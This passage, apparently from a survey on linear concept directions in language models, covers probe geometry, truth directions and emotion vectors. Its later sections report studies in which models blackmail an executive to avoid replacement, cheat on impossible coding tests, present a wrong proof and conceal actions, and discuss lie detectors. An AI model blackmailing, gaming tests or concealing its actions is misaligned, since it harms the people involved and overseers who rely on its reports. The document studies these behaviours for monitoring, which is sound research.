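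Requiring concept directions to be perpendicular does not set their lengths. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing each concept's scale, so they use the simplest option. A causal inner product can thus make fear and anger perpendicular without determining how many units of fear are as strong as one unit of anger.

The researchers tested the idea on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the difference between the words in a pair lined up with the direction estimated from the other pairs much better than the differences between random word pairs did. Most concept directions were nearly perpendicular to each other, apart from those in related groups such as verb forms. When the researchers added the male-to-female direction to the state after "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king"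 as the most likely next word, and the odds of "King" over "king" stayed nearly the same.

These results cover only the final layer, as Park and colleagues state. Lee and colleagues point out that citing the theorems for an earlier layer goes beyond what they prove. This matters because the survey also describes studies in which probing and steering for sentiment worked best in the middle layers. The theory also needs pairs of single tokens that differ in the concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) observes that truthfulness has no such pairs, because no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue. Fear and deception can also depend on a whole passage.

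### Right angles that arise by chance

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that near-perpendicular concepts are not evidence of anything the model has learned. They ran the code from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a later paper by Park's group, on concepts that should not show the reported structure. Categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each gave the same right angles as real animal categories, and so did token vectors from an untrained model. Joy was nearly perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

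They give two reasons. The first is that the inverse covariance "whitens" the token vectors, making them vary equally in every direction. Whitening pushes the vectors towards right angles, and can make them all exactly perpendicular if they have at least as many entries as there are tokens. The second reason is the number of dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so random cosines are typically about 0.02 in the model they tested, which has 2,048 dimensions.

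Park's group had offered a stricter test for hierarchies. The vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal" is nearly perpendicular to the vector for "animal", but this perpendicularity disappears if a random vector $r$ replaces the "animal" vector both times. Lee and colleagues consider the contrast largely trivial. A random $r$ is nearly perpendicular to the "mammal" vector, so the inner product of $r$ with the "mammal" vector minus $r$ is about $-\lVert r\rVert^2$, which cannot be zero.

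The objection is right about the angles, and it also weakens one of the steering results. At the last layer, adding the gender direction changes the log-odds of "King" over "king" by an amount proportional to the causal inner product between that direction and "King" minus "king". Those odds hardly moved because the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the result is not separate evidence that they are. However, the objection does not explain why word pairs lined up with a direction estimated from other pairs when random pairs did not. That evidence for the concept directions still stands, but a right angle between two of them, especially after whitening, does not show that the model represents the two concepts separately.

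In the group's more recent paper, *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) measure the distance between two final-layer states by how much the model's output probabilities differ. For small changes, this amounts to using a covariance of token vectors that gives likely tokens more weight. The inner product therefore varies from state to state, unlike in the group's earlier work, and so does the conversion between decoding and encoding directions.

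They use this to criticise the common practice of steering a model by adding a probe's weights to the model's state, which they call a "type mismatch". In the two-concept example, adding fear's decoding direction, (1, −0.75), to a state raises fear by 1.56 and lowers anger by 0.94, while adding the encoding direction raises fear by 1 and does not change anger.

In an experiment on Gemma-3-4B, the researchers tried to change the next word from a plain verb to its third-person form after a phrase ending in "to build and". Adding the probe's weights to the state made unrelated tokens such as "to" more likely during the change. Dual steering, their alternative, moved probability directly from words like "maintain" to words like "maintains". It steps through values of the model's predicted average token vector instead of the state itself. They proved that, of all states with a given probe score,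 dual steering finds the one whose output probabilities differ least from the original ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The proof applies only where a state determines probabilities through a softmax, as at the final layer.

### Changing the basis

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu apply the same reasoning to activation vectors in general. Suppose someone rewrites every state $h$ as $Ah$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, so that no information is lost. A displacement $v$, such as a difference of means, becomes $Av$. A probe's weights $w$ have to become $A^{-\top}w$, since only then does the probe give every state the same score as before:

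$$(A^{-\top}w)^\top(Ah)=w^\top h$$

If $A$ doubles the first entry, a displacement's first entry also doubles, but a probe's first weight must halve to give the same output. Software stores both as lists of the same length, so they are easy to mistake for the same kind of object.

The table applies two such changes to the running example. One doubles only the first entry, which turns $a$ into (2, 0), $b$ into (1.2, 0.8), $h$ into (6, 4) and the decoding direction into (0.5, −0.75).

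| Quantity | Original | Every entry doubled | Only the first entry doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inner product of $h$ with $a$ | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Projection of $h$ onto unit $a$ | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Cosine of $h$ and $a$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Joint coordinates of $h$ | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |
| $h$ with fear's decoding direction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cosines stay the same under rotation and uniform rescaling, but not under unequal stretching. A claim about a cosine therefore assumes a geometry in which only rotation and uniform rescaling count as harmless changes of description. Projections, distances and steering strengths also need a fixed scale. The joint coordinates in the table do not depend on the geometry, because $h$ is an exact mixture of $a$ and $b$. If the listed directions left part of the state unexplained, the least-squares coordinates would depend on the geometry too, because least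 squares minimises the length of the remainder.

Differences in scale make coordinates hard to compare even within one model. Yao and colleagues note that residual stream vectors grow longer from layer to layer, so a projection of 3 can be a large part of an early activation vector and a small part of a late one. They also describe two well-known steering methods. One normalises its vectors across behaviours and the other does not, so the same steering coefficient does not change activations by the same amount in both. Sofroniew and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by stating their steering strength relative to the length of a typical activation vector.

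Some locations in the network have no natural geometry. An attention layer uses the inner product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector to determine how strongly one position draws on another. Doubling every query and halving every key leaves these inner products unchanged, so the model behaves the same. The same is true of many changes that stretch the keys by different amounts in different directions and adjust the queries to compensate. Yao and colleagues conclude that lengths and cosines among key vectors are not properties of the function the model computes. These changes don't affect the residual stream, so they give no reason to distrust cosines there.

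Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a trained model's weights is a fact about that model, whatever geometry an equivalent model might have. But they answer that this fact concerns those particular weights and the training run that produced them. Before claiming anything more general, researchers need to show that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs, which they rarely do.

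*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* gives some theoretical reason to expect stability, though it does not replace the check. It shows that, although the training objective leaves the ordinary inner product undetermined, gradient descent can favour solutions in which independent concepts are nearly perpendicular under that inner product. According to Lee and colleagues, this analysis too is limited to the last layer.

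The reply is good enough for someone monitoring a single model. They can calibrate a threshold for the projection and apply it to new transcripts using the same weights and layer, regardless of what coordinates an equivalent model would give. This doesn't justify using the threshold at another layer or on a retrained version of the model.

### Which formula suits which claim

| Claim | Suitable formula | What it requires |
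|---|---|---|
| This state scores higher on the fear direction than others from the same model and layer | Projection onto the unit direction | A fixed scale |
| This state points in nearly the same direction as a typical fearful state | Cosine similarity | A similarity geometry, and the same neutral point for both states |
| Fear contributed this much to the state | Joint coordinates, or the inner product with a decoding direction | The other relevant concepts, either on the list or varying in the training data |
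| Adding this vector makes the model's state more fearful | Encoding direction, with its length | A stated scale, such as a fraction of the typical activation length |
| Fear shifts the state in the same way in two settings | Cosine between the two differences of means | A similarity geometry, and the spread of scores |

The spread matters in the last row because a high cosine does not guarantee that a direction learned in one setting will work in another. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give an approximate error rate for a probe that classifies a concept in a new setting, assuming that its scores there follow a bell curve:

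$$P_{\text{error}}\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u\rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the cosine, $\lVert u\rVert$ is the distance between the concept-present and concept-absent averages in the new setting, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the probe's scores there, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a cosine of 0.6 and a distance of 5, the error rate is about 7% if the standard deviation is 1 and 31% if it is 3.

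Premise 1 is about contribution, so a projection alone cannot support it unless the fear direction is perpendicular to everything else in the state. Researchers who have directions for the most likely rival concepts can report the joint coordinate next to the projection. For $h$, the joint coordinate is 0 and the projection is 3. The difference, 0.6 × 5 = 3, is the part of the fear score that came from anger.

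## Whether a direction stands for the concept it is named after

Joint coordinates can remove anger's contribution from a fear score, but they cannot correct a fear direction that partly represents something else. If the frightening stories in the training set also tend to happen at night, the direction will partly represent nighttime, and every coordinate along it will partly measure nighttime too. Premise 2 assumes that this contamination is absent or too small to matter.

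### How the training contrast fixes the direction

Difference of means captures whatever differs on average between the two sets of texts. Suppose that each concept or surface property $k$ shifts the activation vector along its own encoding direction $e_k$, by an amount $c_k$ that varies from text to text, and that the shifts add up. Then

$$\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}=\sum_k\left(\bar c_k^{\,+}-\bar c_k^{\,-}\right)e_k$$

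where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average activation vectors with and without the concept, and $\bar c_k^{\,+}$ and $\bar c_k^{\,-}$ are the average amounts of property $k$ in the same two sets. A property that is equally common on both sides cancels, however strongly the model represents it. Any other property stays in, in proportion to the imbalance.

Suppose the frightening stories contain 4 more units of fear than the calm ones, and a night setting shifts the vector by 3 units at right angles to fear. If 80% of the frightening stories and 30% of the calm ones happen at night, the difference of means is 4 units of fear plus 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units of night. The unit direction is (0.94, 0.35), so a peaceful story about stargazing at night scores about 1 for fear. Adding more stories with the same proportions of night settings would only estimate the same mixture more precisely. A trained probe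 has a similar weakness, since a night setting helps it predict the label.

A direction named after a concept can partly reflect something as trivial as the presence of one word. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, plotted LLaMA-2 models' activation vectors for true and false statements along the directions in which the vectors varied most. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements comparing two numbers grouped by features such as whether they contained "eighty". When they took the vector at a statement's last word instead of its full stop, they sometimes found that statements ending in "China" clustered together, whether true or false.

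The choice of comparison texts can change what a study seems to show. *World Properties without World Models* re-examines a "pain direction" that Tagliabue and colleagues extracted from 25 open models. The texts subtracted to make this direction included sentences about fear and negative emotion, which cancelled much of what pain shares with them and left what pain adds to other kinds of distress. Its cosine was only 0.12 with a fear direction and 0.21 with a negative-emotion direction, which seemed to show that the models represent pain as distinct from distress. When Tagliabue and colleagues rebuilt the directions against a common neutral baseline, the cosines rose to 0.58 and 0.77, because the new pain direction captures mostly distress.

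### Names read off the highest-scoring texts

Researchers often choose or check a direction's name by collecting the texts with the largest coordinates along it and looking for what they share. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that the shared feature can depend on where the texts come from. They ran BERT on sentences from several sources and looked at neuron 221 in the last layer, which is a single entry of the activation vector and so a direction along one axis. The Quora questions with the largest coordinates were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described historical events and began with a date, and the top sentences from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

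Anyone who had looked at only one of these sources would have confidently named the neuron, but the name would have depended on the source. Neuron 221 was not unusual, since each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across four datasets. Two annotators examined sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were high-scoring and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets.

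Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion largely to the layout of BERT's activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and within a region similar sentences lie close together. The sentences farthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and similar, whether or not the direction represents a concept.

They found some directions with a stable meaning. They sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within one dataset, this held for 23–30% of the pairs of neurons and words, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It held in all four datasets for only 1.9% of the pairs. Chance would give less than one pair in a million, but the words most often involved were very common, such as "can", "is" and "are". They call a direction that matches a concept in only one kind of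 text a dataset-level concept direction. An auditor who learns a direction from short stories and applies it to transcripts of a coding agent is assuming that it matches the same concept in both.

### Truth and the things that go with it

Truth is a convenient test case because researchers can confidently label simple factual statements and freely vary their wording. Marks and Tegmark used fixed templates to build small datasets of statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means in English, or which of two numbers is larger. They added versions with "not", and others that joined two statements with "and" or "or". They found that swapping the model's internal states around the full stop between a true and a false statement changed whether the model called the statement true, so they read the activation vector at the full stop.

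The most obvious alternative explanation is that a "truth direction" could only separate likely sentences from unlikely ones, since a language model learns to predict text. For the plain statements about cities, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the model assigns to the text. When the statements contain "not", the correlation is −0.63, because "France" is still the country the model gives the highest probability after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text that states no facts and ends in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated, so truth directions must contain something besides probability.

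Probes transferred well between topics in the larger models, which had 13 and 70 billion parameters. In these models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary. The two topics share little wording, so this result rules out many explanations in which the probes detect something that merely occurs alongside the concept.

The researchers then added each direction to the model's state for false translations, subtracted it for true ones, and asked the model to label the translations true or false. In the table, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled the altered statements as confidently as genuine ones of the opposite kind. All the directions are differences of means.

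| Texts used to learn the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text, no facts | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

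The direction in the last row was learned without any true or false statements, yet it changed the smaller model's verdicts about as well as some of the truth directions did. This is a problem for treating steering as proof that a direction stands for the concept it is named after. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it happened because truth and probability are so closely correlated (0.95) in the translations. If so, testing an intervention only on those statements cannot show whether the direction represents truth or probability.

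### What "not" does to a truth direction

Azaria and Mitchell's probes broke down on negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) also tested an unsupervised method by Burns and colleagues and concluded that it too failed to generalise in very basic ways. The model was LLaMA 30b, according to their post *Still no lie detector for LLMs*.

A two-number example shows how "not" can reverse the true-or-false classifications made with a direction. Let the first entry of the activation vector be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let the second be 2 if the city named in the statement is in the country named and −2 if it isn't, whether or not the statement contains "not".

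| Statement | True? | Activation vector | Score on a direction learned from plain statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 2) | 2.24 |
| Paris is in Australia | No | (−1, −2) | −2.24 |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | (1, −2) | −1.34 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 2) | 1.34 |

In plain statements, the two entries always have the same sign, so difference of means gives the direction (0.45, 0.89), which is mostly association. This direction sorts every plain statement correctly but gets every negated one wrong. A direction learned from all four statements is (1, 0), because association has the same average in the true and false statements and cancels when the means are subtracted.

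More generally, let truth shift the vector by $g$ and association by $q$, at right angles. The direction learned from plain statements and the one learned from negated statements then have a cosine of

$$\frac{g^2-q^2}{g^2+q^2}$$

The two directions are opposite when association dominates, perpendicular when the shifts are equal, and aligned when truth dominates. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Marks and Tegmark found that the directions for plain and negated statements about cities were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, then aligned.

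*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposed that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace of a model's activations. One direction separates true sentences from false ones whatever their form. Along the other, true and false sentences swap sides when they contain a negation. The paper's classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate at detecting more complex lies.

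How much this second dimension matters depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on the negated ones, so they almost always scored the false statement higher. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction explained about 10%. At layer 12, which *Truth is Universal* analysed, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing and not a universal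 property of truth directions.

So the negation failure does not show that models lack a general truth direction. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned the earlier conclusion on similar grounds and suggested that generalisation across negation depends more on the model than on the probe. According to Poulis and colleagues' summary of that paper, truth directions generalised well across simple logical changes to a statement, but less well to harder question-answering benchmarks. Model size also matters. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", but in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction.

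### How far truth directions reach

Results are less consistent outside simple facts. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements reached an AUROC of 0.82. A probe trained on the two-city version, which the model can solve by checking two facts, reached only 0.57 on the five-city lists, little better than guessing. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two, and worse still on sums with three.

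Some of this failure may come from the models rather than the direction. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters and read each statement once, and the researchers did not test what the models would have answered. If a model has not worked out whether a sum is correct, a probe cannot read that from its activations. This does not explain the 0.57 result, because another probe could read the truth of the same statements from the same layer.

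The prompt also changes the direction. For simple facts, the direction learned from bare statements was nearly perpendicular to the one learned when the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct. Asking the question also helped directions transfer. A probe trained on one-step sums then separated true from false statements about cities perfectly, with an average AUROC of 1.0, compared with 0.96 without the question. Sums and cities share no obvious surface feature that would produce this, so it is among the better evidence that the direction relates to correctness.

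The direction may still not stand for truth in the strict sense. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, and accept that they cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". The direction could also stand for the reliability of the source. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests this possibility, though it does not propose it directly. The paper describes a one-layer transformer trained on data where true statements appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The network first memorised individual facts, and over a longer period learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions of later text. This explains why a model that only predicts text might develop a truth direction. But in such data a true statement is also a sign of a reliable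 source, so a direction that stood for reliability would be just as useful. Testing the direction on a false sentence in an otherwise accurate text would help to distinguish truth from reliability.

A direction that tracks truth may still fail to detect deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A perfect truth direction would score such statements as true. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on actual lies by 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt induced the lie, all the detectors did better on more capable models. Cooney then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, after verifying those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Every detector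 based on activations or output probabilities got sharply worse. Only a judge that read the reasoning still did well, with 82% balanced accuracy, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that are visible there. A good score on prompted lies therefore does not establish that a direction stands for lying. One possible explanation for the drop in performance is that prompted lies come with a reason to lie in the text, and the detectors had learned to pick up that reason along with the lie.

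### The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues derived their 171 emotion vectors from a contrast designed to remove one large confound, topic. For every emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of the same 100 topics, from a neighbour's new fence to a tenant's eviction notice, so the effect of topic should cancel. The prompt also banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, and asked for a mixture of first-person and third-person narration.

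Stories on the same topic did not keep the events the same across emotions. Two of the published sample stories involve a grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop. In the one for "desperate", a man whose rent cheque has bounced is pawning his belongings when he notices the ring. In the one for "guilty", a man has secretly pawned the ring his grandmother gave him to propose with. The emotions differ because the events differ, so each vector can contain the kind of predicament as well as the feeling.

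To see whether the vectors work outside the stories, the researchers ran the model on large collections of web documents and chat logs, and confirmed that the highest-scoring passages illustrated the right emotion. This use of top-scoring texts is better than the one that failed with BERT, because the researchers had already named each vector and could have found that the texts didn't match the name. They also calculated which tokens each vector makes more likely if it acts directly on the output. For "desperate", these included "urgent" and "bankrupt", and for "sad" they included "grief" and "tears". Finally, they added the vectors while the model answered the question "What just happened?" The tone sometimes changed, but the model did not start describing events from the stories.

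Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors represent the operative emotion, meaning the one relevant to the text at that position and to what comes next, whoever has it. On eight prompts where the user's mood and a suitable reply differ, the emotion scores at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with those just before the model's reply. The scores just before the reply predicted its emotional content much better, with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the scores at the end of the user's message. When a text describes two people with different emotions and later refers back to one of them, the score for that person's emotion rises again in the later layers.

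Two further sets of vectors, learned from dialogues, separated the speaker's emotion from the other party's. The sets were nearly perpendicular, but they worked the same way for the user, the model and characters called Person 1 and Person 2. So a high "afraid" coordinate while Claude writes a thriller is no evidence about Claude's own situation. The label "fear is relevant here" would be more accurate than "the model is afraid".

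### Steering and the situational reading

Steering with these vectors changes behaviour that matters for safety. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 for this test, because the final one recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. In a second test, the model has to write a function that sums lists and meets an impossible speed requirement, but it can cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test inputs. The table gives the rates of blackmail and cheating when the researchers added or subtracted a vector scaled to 5% of the typical activation length.

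| Behaviour | Vector | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail | Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Cheating on the list task | Desperate | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Cheating on the list task | Calm | 100% | 30% | 0% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, raising the steering strength of the "desperate" vector from −10% to +10% increased the cheating rate from about 5% to about 70%. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, so unpleasant feelings alone don't explain the effect of "desperate". The preference experiment gives similar evidence. Across 35 emotions, the better a vector's activation predicted the model's preferences, the more steering with it shifted them (correlation 0.85).

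*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that the model may instead organise its states by features of the situation, such as how constrained it is, how likely it is that someone is watching, or whether an action can be undone. People describe situations in emotional language, so vectors learned from emotional stories would pick up part of this structure. The "desperate" vector would then stand for an agent running out of options. Steering with it would still work, because it would push the model's state towards the one for that situation.

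Peiris draws the evidence mainly from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. Vectors for positive emotions made the model more likely to take destructive actions, and vectors for negative emotions made it less likely to. A vector for a "perfectionist" persona, which is not an emotion, also made such actions less likely. In another episode, the model tried to complete an impossible proof. The reading on the "desperate" vector rose as the model tried, then fell once it settled on a trivial trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings then rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris considers the rise in "satisfied" anomalous if the vectors track emotions, but natural if they track the situation of presenting finished work.

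These arguments are weaker than they look. People are often satisfied with wrong proofs, because satisfaction depends on what they believe they have achieved. There is also no contradiction in fear restraining people and desperation making them reckless. Peiris replies that the emotional reading is hard to falsify if each emotion can have its own effect. This is a fair point, but the situational reading has the same problem until someone measures the situational directions it relies on. The note also claims that steering with desperation changed the model's tone but not its behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues found the reverse on the list task, where the model cheated more but its writing showed no clear sign of desperation.

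Still, one of Sofroniew and colleagues' own results gives the situational reading good support. In a version of the Tylenol prompt, a cheerful user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for more. The "terrified" score is higher for the larger dose, even within the user's message. Since nobody in the text is terrified, the vector appears to register danger, or the fear that somebody ought to feel.

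Other results fit emotion better. In the texts about two people, a sentence calling one of them calm is enough to reactivate the "calm" vector when the text mentions that person again, even without a situation that would explain the emotion. Together, these findings suggest that the vectors respond both to emotions and to the circumstances that usually cause them. Sofroniew and colleagues count situations likely to provoke an emotion among the things an emotion vector should detect. The overdose result is a success under that definition, but it would mislead an auditor who takes "terrified" to describe someone's state of mind.

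### Tests that separate a concept from its companions

**Held-out contexts.** Testing a probe on new texts helps to separate the concept from a correlated feature only if that feature is missing from the new texts or behaves differently in them. *World Properties without World Models* gives an example from geography. Linear probes on Llama-2-7B predict the latitude and longitude of places they were not trained on, and explain 88% of the variance. But a predictor given only each place's country explains 96–97%, so the probes may be relying on country. With a random split, nearly every test place shares a country with places in the training set. When the test places came from a continent excluded from training, the probe's predictions were worse than guessing the average location. Similarly, statements about cities are a harder test for a truth probe trained on sums than for one trained on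 statements about other cities. Control tasks, in which a probe has to learn arbitrary labels, check for memorisation and would not have revealed the problem with the geography probes.

A story written without the word "desperate" can still mention eviction notices and bounced cheques, so its vocabulary can still indicate the emotion. The same paper averaged static word vectors over stories that another model wrote under such a ban, and assigned 41–51% of the stories to the right one of 12 emotions, compared with 8% for guessing. Directions built only from the vectors for the emotion words, without any stories, got 28–33% right. In comments written by people, removing every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered the average AUROC by only about 0.01. This baseline takes little compute to run on any set of implicit cases. Only model performance above the baseline is evidence of something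 beyond vocabulary.

Matched pairs keep the words nearly constant and change the meaning. In one pair from Sofroniew and colleagues, a user says that things in their marriage have been either "really hard" or "really good", then describes an anniversary party in identical words. Over the description of the party, the "happy" readings differ little in early layers but substantially in late ones. Averaging word vectors over the shared sentence could not produce that difference. But a pair controls only for what it holds constant. Changing the Tylenol dose, for example, changes the danger, the fear that would be appropriate and the reply the user needs, all at once.

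To tell whether a direction stands for a concept or a closely related one, researchers need cases where only one of the two is present. Peiris proposes applying the emotion vectors to episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed its actions, which Anthropic analysed with sparse-autoencoder features and written descriptions of the activations. If the emotion readings stayed flat while the concealment features were active, monitoring emotions would miss some dangerous behaviour. But this would not show that the "desperate" vector is misnamed, since a model could conceal something without any emotion being relevant. Peiris also asks whether features for cheating become active before desperation rises. Even if they do, the vector could still stand for desperation, because someone has to notice that they are cornered before they can despair over it.

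A more direct test would cross the two candidates. With fear and danger, this takes four kinds of story. The scores here are invented.

| | Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Afraid** | A hiker panics at a charging bear: 6 | A hiker panics at a rustling squirrel: 4 |
| **Not afraid** | A hiker naps, unaware of the bear behind the tent: 3 | A hiker naps in an empty meadow: 1 |

Ordinary fear stories and calm stories mostly fall in the top-left and bottom-right cells, which differ by 5. The full table lets us separate the effects of fear and danger on that difference. The top row averages 5 and the bottom row 2, so fear accounts for 3. The left column averages 4.5 and the right column 2.5, so danger accounts for the other 2. If the researcher relearns the direction by subtracting the bottom row from the top, with equal numbers of stories in each cell, the effect of danger cancels out.

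Even a crossed design needs checking on natural text. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction that would follow a character's emotion even when the character was hiding it, writing fiction or discussing someone else. They trained a probe on dialogues of all these kinds to choose between 15 emotions. On held-out dialogues, it was right 76% of the time for hidden emotions and 83% when the character was discussing others, against 7% by chance. But on a large collection of ordinary documents, its scores were very low, and the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

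## When a coordinate counts as large

Premise 3 requires the coordinate along a fear direction to be higher than it is when fear is absent. A coordinate of 20 does not show that a text is frightening, because a weather report might also score 20.

### What all activation vectors have in common

*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* cites evidence from 2021 that the average activation vector in GPT-2 Small and BERT is non-zero at every layer. Each activation vector therefore contains a shared component that does not depend on the particular text, and its inner product with a concept direction includes that component's contribution.

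Suppose a model's average state is (20, 50) on calm texts and (24, 50) on frightening texts. The difference of means is (4, 0), which gives a unit direction of (1, 0). The subtraction removes the part common to both averages, but that part remains when a researcher uses the direction to score a single text. The average calm text therefore scores 20 and the average frightening text 24. Cosine similarity does not remove the common part either, and the two averages have cosines of 0.37 and 0.43 with the direction.

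*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) studied models that generate both text and images. The activation vectors of text and image tokens lie in separate regions, but for many concepts the difference of means learned from text pointed in a similar direction to the one learned from images. In the model UniAR, adding the text vectors to image tokens at middle layers had on average 84% of the effect of adding the image vectors. A threshold on the coordinate may not carry over as well as the direction does, because the two kinds of token have different average activations.

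A few entries of the activation vector can also dominate the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that often just one to three dimensions determine most of the cosine similarity between states in models such as BERT and GPT-2, and that these dimensions are not the ones that matter most to the model's behaviour. If one entry is 100 in every text and the other 999 are each 1 or −1 at random, two unrelated texts have a cosine of about 0.91. When such an entry varies, it can shift the coordinate along a concept direction that gives it only a small weight. With a weight of 0.05, a change of 40 in the entry moves the coordinate by 2.

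The most extreme values, which researchers call massive activations, occur at a few tokens, typically including the first. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a few early layers produce them, and they persist through the middle layers because the residual stream is a running total. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B the state at such a token stays nearly the same whatever the input. A coordinate measured there is therefore nearly constant, but it can distort an average. If the first token scores 300 for fear and all the others score 0, the mean is 6 for a text of 50 tokens and 0.6 for a text of 500, so the shorter text appears more frightening. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged from the 50th token on, which avoids this distortion. Changing the architecture may not remove the outliers, since *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*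 (2026) found that when small models had a separate, protected channel for their answer, the same outlier reappeared inside it.

Even without these outliers, the length of the activation vector varies by model and token. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured this length three quarters of the way through each of seven models. The table gives the standard deviation of the length as a percentage of its average.

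| Model | Last token of the prompt | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 140% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 479% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53% | 100% | 21% |

The figures in the middle column are so large because they pool positions with very different typical lengths, especially the first position. The kind of text also affects the figures. At the last prompt token, Gemma's figure was 17% on biomedical questions and 88% on scientific papers.

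### Choosing a baseline

Centring subtracts the average state from every state before computing the coordinate. In the fear example, subtracting (20, 50) leaves the average calm text at 0 and the average frightening text at 4. Centring shifts all projections by the same amount, so it does not change their order, but it can change the order of cosines. Standardising also divides each entry by its standard deviation, so that no entry dominates just because its scale is large. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this corrects for the rogue dimensions. Standardising also changes the geometry, so the researcher has to relearn the concept direction from the standardised vectors.

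A researcher can also standardise the coordinate itself against texts without the concept:

$$z(h)=\frac{d\cdot h-m_0}{s_0}$$

Here $d$ is the unit direction, and $m_0$ and $s_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinate on concept-absent text. If $m_0$ is 20, a coordinate of 24 has a $z$ of 2.7 when the standard deviation is 1.5 and only 0.5 when it is 8. In the first case, about 0.4% of concept-absent states would score higher if the scores follow a bell curve. Real scores may have a longer tail, so counting the concept-absent texts that exceed the value is safer.

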